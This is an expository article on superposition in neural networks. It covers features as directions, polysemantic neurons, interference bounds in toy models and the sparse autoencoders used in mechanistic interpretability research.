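# Superposition in Neural Networks and the Case for Studying Groups of Features

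## Neurons, features and the question of which parts to study

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The idea of superposition comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations. Researchers in this field must choose early on which parts of the network to examine. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a large network without labeling what they represent. If features share dimensions, a part that looks like a natural unit may carry pieces of several unrelated features, and an explanation built from such parts may be wrong.

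### Activation vectors, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer holds a list of $m$ numbers, called its activation vector. The list also describes a point in $m$-dimensional space, with one axis per number, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from this geometric picture.

Much of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation vector for each position in the text. Attention modules carry information from one position to another. Between them sit multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the incoming vector $h$ by a matrix $W_1$, which usually produces a much longer list, then applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry of that list, and finally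 multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$ to get back to the original length:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

$b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants that the network learns. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A neuron is one entry of the long middle list, so its output for a given input is a single number, taken after $\sigma$ is applied.

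Attention modules and MLPs add their output to the vector they received and pass on the sum. This running sum is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits this picture to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vector at any depth equals the vector for the input token plus everything that earlier components have written, so a researcher can ask what each component contributed.

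### Features as directions

Most work on superposition assumes that a network writes each feature along a fixed direction in activation space. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out the idealised form. With $n$ features, the activation vector is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length one, the feature direction, and $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of $x$ with $v_i$, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If all the directions stand at right angles, the answer is exactly $a_i$. If $v_i$ overlaps with the direction of another active feature, some of that feature's strength leaks into the reading, and this error is called interference. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles, so a layer with more features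 than that has to accept some overlap, and how it keeps the damage small is a question of geometry.

The best-known example of features as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that only the final representation has to be linear. Working out whether a text is sarcastic may take a complicated nonlinear computation, but the network can still represent the result as a direction.

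Features also tend to be sparse, meaning that the number active on any one input, $k$, is far smaller than $n$. Only a minority of texts are in French, for example, and fewer still are about the rules of cricket. Sparsity makes overlap less of a problem, because two overlapping features interfere only on inputs where at least one of them is active, and they seldom need to be read correctly at the same time.

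Researchers have not settled how far the assumption that features are directions holds. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, in which every concept has its own direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The weak version has good support. Linear classifiers can detect many properties from activation vectors, and adding a vector to the activations can change a model's behaviour as intended. Researchers have also found features that lie along curves or spread over several dimensions, which is evidence against the strong version. The word "feature" has no settled definition either. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the one in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. Barez and colleagues instead require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect behaviour related to it, and they don't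 specify its geometric shape. Some of the disagreement over what to study is about how to define a feature.

### Why the nonlinearity favours the neuron axes

A feature direction could point anywhere. Whether there is any reason for it to line up with an axis depends on the layer.

If we rotate the residual stream or a word embedding space by a matrix $M$ and put the inverse rotation $M^{-1}$ into the weights that read from it, the network computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate has changed. The old axes therefore had no special role, and Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has a non-privileged basis.

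The trick fails in the middle of an MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons receive the values $(1, -1)$, a ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$. The results differ, so the axes matter and the layer has a privileged basis. This favors giving a feature its own neuron during training, because when two features share a neuron, the ReLU acts on their sum and cannot switch off only one of them.

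A privileged basis allows features to align with its axes, but many features in real networks do not. Theory predicts that the residual stream has no privileged basis, but in March 2023 researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that individual coordinates of the stream stand out in trained transformers. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

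### The neuron for cats and cars

Choosing which unit to study would be easy if every neuron represented one feature, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (2017) gave an early, often-repeated example from GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the picture step by step until a chosen neuron responds strongly. A single picture can mislead because it shows only one of the things that excite the neuron, so the researchers produced several at once and rewarded differences between them. For most neurons, the pictures were variations on a theme, such as different kinds of ball, but for unit 55 of layer mixed4e they showed cats, foxes and cars.

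In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to this neuron and listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars as its triggers. The optimised pictures contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork as separate elements, which is evidence against the neuron responding to some subtle resemblance between a cat's face and a car's grille. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. They wanted to read algorithms off the weights between neurons, and worried that polysemantic neurons would make this difficult. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one by one.

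In the layer mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars cleanly by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, difficulty distinguishing them could hardly explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues called the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. Researchers who favour neurons as the unit of study have since reinterpreted this evidence.

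Researchers already disagreed in 2017 about whether neuron axes are more meaningful than other directions in activation space. *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions often seemed interpretable too, though less often than neurons did. This result gives some reason to treat neurons as units of study, but there could still be better directions that are not neuron axes and are unlikely to be found by random sampling.

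### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is a property researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one possible cause of it. A neuron can respond to several unrelated features even when its layer has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$. Give each feature its own neuron and both neurons are clean. Now turn the two feature directions by 45 degrees. The neurons hold

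$$y_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and each of them reacts to both features. (A constant added to $y_1$ keeps it above zero, so that a ReLU would not cut it off.) Yet the directions are still at right angles. Adding the two neurons and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back $f_1$ exactly, with no interference, and subtracting them gives $f_2$. There are two features in two dimensions and nothing overlaps. Training may well leave features in such a position despite the privileged basis. If they seldom occur together, mistakes on the rare inputs that contain both cost little, and the pull towards the axes is weak. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features.

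A neuron can also mix inputs because the mixture is useful for the computation. For example, a small network can multiply $x$ by $y$ using the identity $xy = \frac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$, with some of its neurons approximating each square. A researcher who varies one input at a time will find a neuron that responds to both large $x$ and large $y$, and may call it polysemantic. But one could equally say that $x+y$ is the real feature and that the researcher was looking for the wrong one. Similarly, a neuron may seem polysemantic when it responds to a single concept that people have no word for.

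In other cases, a network may not represent features as directions at all. It might encode a property nonlinearly, for instance in the length of the activation vector, so that no fixed direction corresponds to it. It might also memorise arbitrary facts in something like a hash table, where each item is a dense pattern of on and off values and no unit means anything by itself. Training probably does not produce the extreme versions of this, but they show that neurons could appear to respond to unrelated things even in a network with no feature directions to superpose.

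The remedy depends on the cause. If the features are merely rotated, a researcher only has to find the rotation that puts each feature on its own axis, but no such rotation exists when there are more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated that case in small networks trained on artificial data, where they knew the features in advance. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues put it. Polysemantic neurons are common in these models, but they would be common under several of the other explanations too.

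### Distributed representation, old and new

The idea that one unit can help represent many things is much older than the transformer. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted a local scheme, with one unit per entity, with a distributed one, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities. They showed that units with broad, overlapping ranges can represent a feature more accurately than the same number of narrowly tuned units, but only if the features present at any moment are sparse. They also used the word "interference" for the harm that stored items do to unrelated ones. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that what traditional cognitive science treats as a single symbol corresponds in a network to many "subsymbols", the activities of individual units, so on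 his account no single unit represents a concept.

Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) argued that the old term "distributed representation" covers two competing strategies, composition and superposition. In composition, a network with a neuron for "green" and a neuron for "square" represents a green square by activating both. In the most extreme form of superposition, the network gives every coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over four on-off neurons, which have 16 joint states. In general, no weighted sum of these four neurons will pick out "green". The strategies conflict because a layer has a limited number of states. If $n$ on-off features may occur in any combination, the layer needs $2^n$ distinct states, but $m$ on-off neurons have only $2^m$, so $n$ cannot exceed $m$. If features never combine, the same neurons can represent up to $2^m$ of them. Sparse features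 fall in between. They combine, but so few at a time that most combinations never occur, and the unused states leave room for more features. The rotated code of the previous example is also distributed, but Olah sets it aside as trivial because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged.

### Neurons, directions or groups

Researchers often look for feature directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is a candidate feature of the original network.

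Researchers disagree about whether the entries in a learned dictionary are the right parts to study. Some study single feature directions and hold that each direction's meaning and effect can be understood alone once it is separated from the directions it overlaps with. Others study groups of features and hold that the arrangement or joint effect of several features carries information that no single member carries. Others study neurons, the units on which the nonlinearity acts, and hold that these are intelligible enough to build explanations from without a learned dictionary.

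## How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

An activation vector is a sum of feature directions, which we can write as a matrix product:

$$h = Wx = \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j w_j$$

The activation vector is $h$, and $x$ lists the strengths of the $n$ features on one input. The matrix $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and column $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. When $n$ is larger than $m$, many different lists $x$ produce the same $h$, so no procedure can recover every possible $x$ from $h$. Recovery is possible only because few features are active at a time. Its accuracy depends on the angles between the columns of $W$, which features occur together, and the decoder, which is the procedure that estimates $x$ from $h$.

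### Reading one feature

The simplest decoder takes the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$. If all directions have length one, the result is

$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The sum is the interference. A positive overlap makes the reading too high, and a negative one makes it too low. Only active features contribute, so the error in reading feature $i$ changes from input to input even though the weights stay the same.

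A network may read a feature along a different direction from the one it was written along. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a "cat" direction that overlaps with a "happy" direction. If the readout for "cat" is at right angles to "happy", it returns the strength of "cat" exactly. This can't work for every feature when there are more features ($n$) than dimensions ($m$). The table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature has rank at most $m$, but reading every feature exactly would require a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank $n$.

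To see how large the interference is, suppose the directions are random. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions is zero on average and typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size, which is 0.016 for $m = 4096$. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) works out that each overlap has variance $1/m$, so that $k$ active features of strength 1 produce noise with a standard deviation of about

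$$\sqrt{k/m}$$

For $m = 4096$ and $k = 50$, the standard deviation is 0.11. The readout is about 1 for a present feature and about 0 for an absent one, so a threshold of 0.5 nearly always tells them apart. An absent feature's readout must be 4.5 standard deviations too high to cross the threshold, which happens about three times in a million. If the layer stores a million features, there will still be about three false detections on a typical input.

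The total number of features doesn't appear in the noise formula. It matters only because more features mean more chances for a rare error, which is why a layer can hold so many. The proof by Garg and colleagues guarantees room for about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions if no two overlap by more than 0.1, and about ten billion if the limit is 0.15.

### How small the overlaps can be

A careful arrangement of the directions might do better than a random one, but only slightly. For $n$ directions of length one,

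$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, derive this in a few steps. The matrix $W^\top W$ contains all the dot products between directions. Its diagonal consists of $n$ ones, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $m$ of them differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those $m$ are equal, which makes it $n^2/m$. This is also the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix, and subtracting the $n$ diagonal entries leaves the bound. Since the largest overlap can't be smaller than the average one, it follows that

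$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

This is the Welch bound. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, it is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, the typical overlap of random directions. Equiangular tight frames meet the bound exactly because all their pairs of directions overlap by the same amount. Liu, Liu and Gore note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that such frames can contain only about $m^2/2$ directions. With more features than that, some pairs must overlap by more than the bound.

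Geometry alone therefore can't eliminate the interference, and a purely linear decoder handles it badly. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions and 50 of them active, each reading has an error variance of only 0.012. Summed over all 100,000 readings, however, the error is about 1,200, while the squared strengths of the active features add up to 50. Almost all of the error consists of small false readings on inactive features. Better readout directions can reduce this error only to a limited extent. Shi and colleagues show that for $n$ uncorrelated features of equal variance in $m$ dimensions, the best linear decoder leaves at least $n - m$ features' worth of variance unexplained, so on average it explains at most a share $m/n$, or 4% here. The obvious remedy is a nonlinear step that sets small readings to zero.

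### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case with more features than dimensions is a layer that holds a single number. Let two features be on or off, each with probability $p$ and independently of the other, and let the layer store their difference:

$$h = x_1 - x_2$$

The two directions are $+1$ and $-1$, an antipodal pair, and they overlap as much as two directions can. Shi and colleagues compare two decoders for this code.

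The first uses a ReLU. It takes $\text{ReLU}(h)$ as its estimate of $x_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ as its estimate of $x_2$. If only the first feature is on, $h = 1$ and the estimates are 1 and 0, as they should be. If only the second is on, they are 0 and 1, and if both are off, they are both 0. The decoder fails only when both features are on, because then $h = 0$ and both look absent. This happens with probability $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the share of its variance that the decoder explains is

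$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For features that are on 1% of the time, this is 99%.

The second decoder is the best linear one. Half of the variation in $h$ comes from $x_1$ and half from $x_2$, and a linear function of $h$ cannot separate them. The decoder therefore explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

A researcher who fits a linear classifier to this layer to detect $x_1$ would get a mediocre score and might think the layer barely represents the feature, even though a single ReLU recovers it almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues also conclude that a low score for a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent.

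The example also shows when sharing a dimension is better than dropping a feature. If the layer used its one dimension for $x_1$ and always guessed 0 for $x_2$, its expected squared error would be $p$. Sharing gives an error of $2p^2$, because the layer gets both features wrong whenever they occur together, so sharing is better when $p$ is below one half. (A fairer comparison lets the layer that drops $x_2$ guess its average instead of 0, and then sharing with this ReLU decoder is better when $p$ is below one third.) Dropping a feature causes error whenever that feature occurs, but sharing causes error only when two features occur together, which is much less common if the features are rare.

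### Five features in a plane

In the antipodal pair the overlap is negative, so a ReLU alone removes it. With five features in two dimensions, some overlaps must be positive. If five directions of length one are spaced 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbours overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.309$ and the other pairs by $\cos 144° = -0.809$.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. Its two neighbours, features 2 and 5, each give a false reading of 0.309. The readings of features 3 and 4 are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero. Adding a bias of $-0.309$ before the ReLU makes every absent feature read 0, but it also reduces feature 1's reading from 1 to 0.691.

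Now suppose features 1 and 3 are active, and feature 2, which lies between them, is absent. Feature 2 receives 0.309 from each, 0.618 in total, and the bias removes only half of that, leaving 0.309. Features 1 and 3 each receive $-0.809$ from the other, which reduces their readings to 0.191, and the bias pushes these below zero.

| Active features | Readings of features 1 to 5 before the bias | After the bias and ReLU |
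|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.500, −1.618, −0.500 | 1.000, 1.000, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.500, −0.500 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, features 1 and 3 are active, but the decoder detects only feature 2. The bias is large enough to cancel what either feature adds to the readout of feature 2 alone, but not what they add together. Testing that readout by switching on the other features one at a time would therefore not reveal the error. Of the ten possible pairs, the decoder reads the five pairs of neighbours correctly and makes this kind of error on the other five.

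When features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, the layer holds $w_1 + w_3$, which points exactly along $w_2$ and has length 0.618. The layer holds the same vector when feature 2 is active alone with strength 0.618. If strengths can take any value between 0 and 1, no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

The shrinkage of true readings is easier to repair. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) that multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A network can therefore lengthen all its directions and enlarge the bias to match, until a lone feature of strength 1 reads 1 again. In the pentagon, this scales the readings up by a factor of 1.45, so the false reading of feature 2 also grows, from 0.309 to 0.447.

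### What the 2022 toy model learned

The pair and the pentagon are not just convenient constructions. Elhage and colleagues found both in small networks that had learned their own directions by training. Their toy model compresses a list of features and tries to restore it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each entry of $x$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $W$ and the biases $b$ to make the weighted squared error small:

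$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts, reflecting that some features are more useful for a task than others. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same model without the ReLU.

At every level of sparsity, the linear model used its $m$ dimensions for the $m$ most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU model did the same when the features were dense. With five dense features and two dimensions, it stored two features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions at lower sparsity than the most important ones did.

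The loss shows why the ReLU makes such a difference. When features are very sparse, most inputs that matter contain just one active feature. If that feature has strength 1, the loss summed over the possible cases is

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second is the interference. In the linear model, the second sum contains $(w_j \cdot w_i)^2$ instead, so every overlap adds to the loss, and representing more than $m$ features never lowers the total loss. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss on these inputs, and a negative bias keeps small positive overlaps from adding to it as well. Interference still causes errors on inputs with two or more active features, as in the pentagon, but these inputs become rare as sparsity rises.

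The change from one way of storing a feature to another is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues studied it with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. They trained ten models at each setting and compared the results with the calculated losses of three solutions: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both as an antipodal pair. The best solution jumped directly from one to another. In the earlier example with on-off features, if the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, dropping the second gives a loss of $Ip$ and storing both gives a loss of $(1 + I)p^2$. The best solution switches where these losses are equal, at $p = I/(1+I)$. Elhage and colleagues call this abrupt switch a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice.

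Their map of the solutions left out one case. According to Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath found it by calculating the exact loss for the version without a bias. When the two features are dense and both important, the model represents them in the same direction with about equal weight, so its single dimension holds something like their sum. McGrath called this a "confused feature".

### Fractions of a dimension

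To measure how much of the space a feature occupies, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum includes $j = i$. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$, a dimension to itself. Each feature in an antipodal pair has $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps of one feature with the other four add up to 1.5, so $D_i = 1/2.5 = 2/5$. The sum of $D_i$ over all features is at most $m$, a result that Shi and colleagues credit to Scherlis and others. The pentagon reaches this limit, since five times 2/5 is 2.

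Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions over a range of sparsities. The dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, although the researchers had expected them to fall smoothly as the features became sparser and more of them fitted in. Each fraction corresponded to a particular shape: 3/4 to a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 to a triangle, 1/2 to an antipodal pair, 2/5 to a pentagon and 3/8 to a square antiprism (a twisted cube with eight corners). These shapes are polytopes, the general term for polygons, polyhedra and their counterparts in higher dimensions. Several of them also solve the old physics problem of how charges that repel each other spread out over a sphere.

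A model with 30 dimensions splits the space into small blocks at right angles to each other and arranges the features in each block as a separate polytope, rather than forming one huge polytope. A feature then interferes only with the few others in its own block. This lowers the chance that several active features push the same reading in the same direction, which was the problem with the pentagon.

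When one feature differs from the rest, the shape they form distorts, and a large enough difference changes it into another shape. Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's five features rarer, and the other four moved towards it and took up some of its space. Once it occurred about 2.5 times less often than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the model stopped representing the rare feature. Correlations between features change the arrangement in other ways.

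Much of this may not carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that part of it was peculiar to their model. Shi and colleagues report that in a related model with a quadratic loss, features tend to share one large block instead of forming many small shapes. A model that stores thousands of features may not usually arrange them in blocks either, and more recent work has studied that case directly.

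### The toy model at a larger size

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the model's width (its number of dimensions). Even narrow models represented more features than they had dimensions, but they dropped the rest. The represented features had directions of roughly normal length, while the dropped features had directions of almost no length. Nothing in the data distinguished the two groups, since all the features occurred equally often. As the width grew, the model represented more features, and beyond a critical width it represented all of them.

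The explanation is the same trade-off as in the two-feature example. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount, whatever the width. Representing it adds interference, which shrinks as the width grows. Guo and colleagues calculate that the two balance when the width is of the order of

$$k \log\frac{n}{k}$$

with $k$ the average number of active features. That comes to about 265 for their settings, up to a constant factor. Below the critical width, extra dimensions reduce the loss only slowly. Above it, the loss falls in proportion to $1/m$. In contrast to the jumps in the two-feature model, the share of features represented rises smoothly to 100%, although each single feature is either in or out.

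In these large models, the overlaps behave much like those of random directions. Guo and colleagues predict the loss well by treating interference as random noise and setting the average squared overlap to the smallest value the Welch bound allows, which is close to $1/m$. They say the neat polytopes appear when only a few features are active in a few dimensions. When some features occur more often than others, the common ones get more room and have less interference, and the model represents the rare ones last.

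*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) confirmed part of the 2022 findings mathematically by proving upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss that nearly coincide when features are very sparse. The evidence for language models is less direct. Liu, Liu and Gore found that the loss of several openly available models also falls roughly as $1/m$, as expected if interference between features is the main source of error. Shi and colleagues accept the fit but consider the mechanism unproven, and other causes could produce the same curve.

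### How wide a layer has to be

Training determines which features a layer holds. Mathematics can give a firmer answer about how many dimensions the layer needs for all its features to be read back. In some published results, this number grows with the square of the number of active features, and in others only in proportion to it. The results differ because they assume different decoders, and because some require decoding to succeed on every possible combination of active features while others allow rare failures.

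The strictest demand is that one fixed linear map must recover every combination of up to $k$ active features, each to within an error $\varepsilon$. Garg and colleagues show that a width of about

$$\frac{k^2 \log n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, up to a constant. In the worst case, all $k$ active features overlap with the same readout in the same direction and nothing cancels, so each overlap must stay below $\varepsilon/k$. Overlaps shrink only with the square root of the width, so making them $k$ times smaller takes $k^2$ times as many dimensions.

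A different choice of directions can't do much better. Garg and colleagues prove that any such linear scheme needs a width of at least the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}$$

They argue that if the layer is narrower than this, at least one readout responds to $2k$ or more other features by more than $\varepsilon/k$ each. At least $k$ of these responses have the same sign, so an input that activates just those $k$ features pushes the reading off by more than $\varepsilon$. Shi and colleagues state that the lower bound holds when the tolerance is fixed and below one half, the number of features is very large, and $k$ is at least 2 and grows no faster than $\log n$.

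This limit also applies to a ReLU with a bias. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds for any readout that consists of a weighted sum, a bias and an increasing nonlinearity, if it must correctly distinguish on from off for every combination. With the antipodal pair, the ReLU did much better than a linear decoder on average because both features are rarely on at once. If it must handle that case too, it fails like the linear decoder.

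Ivanitskiy and colleagues work out exactly where the failures begin for equiangular tight frames. In one example, 50 on-off features share 25 dimensions, and every pair of directions overlaps by $+1/7$ or $-1/7$. With three features active, the readout is at most $3/7$ for an absent feature and at least $1 - 2/7 = 5/7$ for a present one, because the two other active features can each subtract at most $1/7$. Any threshold between these values works for every combination. With four active, the readout can be $4/7$ for either an absent or a present feature, so no single threshold works for every combination. They also show a set of six active features that the same frame recovers without a mistake. In general, such frames handle every combination only up to about $\sqrt{m}$ active features, but they handle nearly all random combinations up to on the order of $m/\log n$ active features, which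 is far higher for wide layers.

Vompa reaches a similar conclusion for linear readouts. If the set of active features is fixed and the directions are random, a width of about

$$\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

is enough to keep every reading within $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. The square has disappeared because positive and negative overlaps now mostly cancel. The difference in numbers is large. For 100,000 features, 50 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this formula gives about 6,700 dimensions. The constants in the proof by Garg and colleagues give about 460,000 for a guarantee on every combination, which is more than one dimension per feature. That proof may well be wasteful, but a guarantee without exceptions is plainly expensive.

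Sparse optimisation needs far fewer dimensions and still handles every combination. It computes all the readings together by searching among the lists $x'$ that satisfy $Wx' = h$ for the one whose entries have the smallest total size, $\sum_j |x'_j|$, which favours explanations with few active features. Mathematicians studying compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, have known since the 2000s that a width of order $k \log(n/k)$ is enough for exact recovery.

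| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Number of dimensions, up to constants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of $k$ features | $k^2 \log n$ is enough, and nearly this many are necessary | Garg and colleagues |
| One linear map | A fixed combination, random directions, rare failures allowed | $k \log n$ is enough | Vompa |
| Weighted sum, bias and ReLU | Every combination of $k$ on-off features | At least about $k^2$ | Garg and colleagues |
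| Weighted sum, bias and ReLU | Random combinations of on-off features, rare failures allowed | $k \log n$ is enough for well-spread directions | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination of $k$ features | $k \log(n/k)$ is enough for suitable directions | Shi and colleagues |

The condition on the last row, according to Shi and colleagues, is that the matrix $W$ must nearly preserve the length of every sparse list of features. Random directions have this property with high probability if the layer is wide enough, but directions that are merely far apart may not. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem by storing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the widest spacing possible for three directions. A dark red, with one third of full red and nothing else, then has the same activation vector as a light salmon made of full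 red and two thirds each of green and blue. No decoder can separate them unless it is restricted in advance to colours with at most two of the three present, which rules out the salmon. The pentagon also fails the condition. Given the vector for features 1 and 3 together, sparse optimisation returns feature 2 alone, because a single feature of strength 0.618 has a smaller total than two features of strength 1.

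It is unclear whether trained networks use the extra room that sparse optimisation offers. A neuron in the next layer decodes in one step, with a weighted sum and a nonlinearity, so the $k^2$ limit applies if it has to be right every time. Successive layers could in principle refine an estimate step by step. If they do, a network might store features more densely than a one-step decoder can read. This would affect sparse autoencoders, since a standard SAE also finds its active latents in one step.

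Vompa tested this by giving SAEs a decoder that works in several steps. On CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, 16 rounds of correction raised the share of variance explained from 70% to 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the same method gave no clear gain, and with more rounds it damaged the model's predictions more than the one-step SAE did. A different method, which repeatedly picks the strongest feature and subtracts its contribution, cut the damage by more than half. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large feature strengths in the language model, which mask the smaller ones until they are subtracted. The results fit the idea that one-step decoders miss something, but they don't measure how densely either model packs its features. Vompa calls the link between the theory and real language models speculative.

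All the decoders in the table also assume that $W$ is known. In the toy model, researchers can read the feature directions from $W$ after training. In a language model, they have only samples of $h$ and must estimate the directions and the feature strengths together. Different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activation vectors about equally well, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that researchers have found the features the network uses.

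## The case for single feature directions

Researchers who study single feature directions think that neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because each one contributes to many directions, and that we should recover the directions and study those instead. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical reason. The number of states a layer can be in grows exponentially with its size, so nobody can survey them all. Bricken and colleagues see no way to explain such a layer unless it breaks up into independent parts that a person can understand one at a time.

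Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the need to recover features by training networks without superposition. They allowed very few neurons to be active at once, in the extreme case only one, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To see why, suppose a layer has one on-off neuron, and each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A's token perfectly, but on all other inputs it assigns equal probability to three tokens. Its average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues concluded that researchers have to extract the features after training.

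### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

An SAE first computes a strength for each of its latents from the activation vector $h$. This part is the encoder:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\left(e_i \cdot (h - b_d) + b_i\right)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild $h$ as a weighted sum of the latents' directions:

$$\hat h = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training sets the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $b_d$. There are usually many more latents than dimensions, but most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero on any one input, so the list of strengths is a sparse code. The loss, averaged over a large sample of activation vectors, is

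$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

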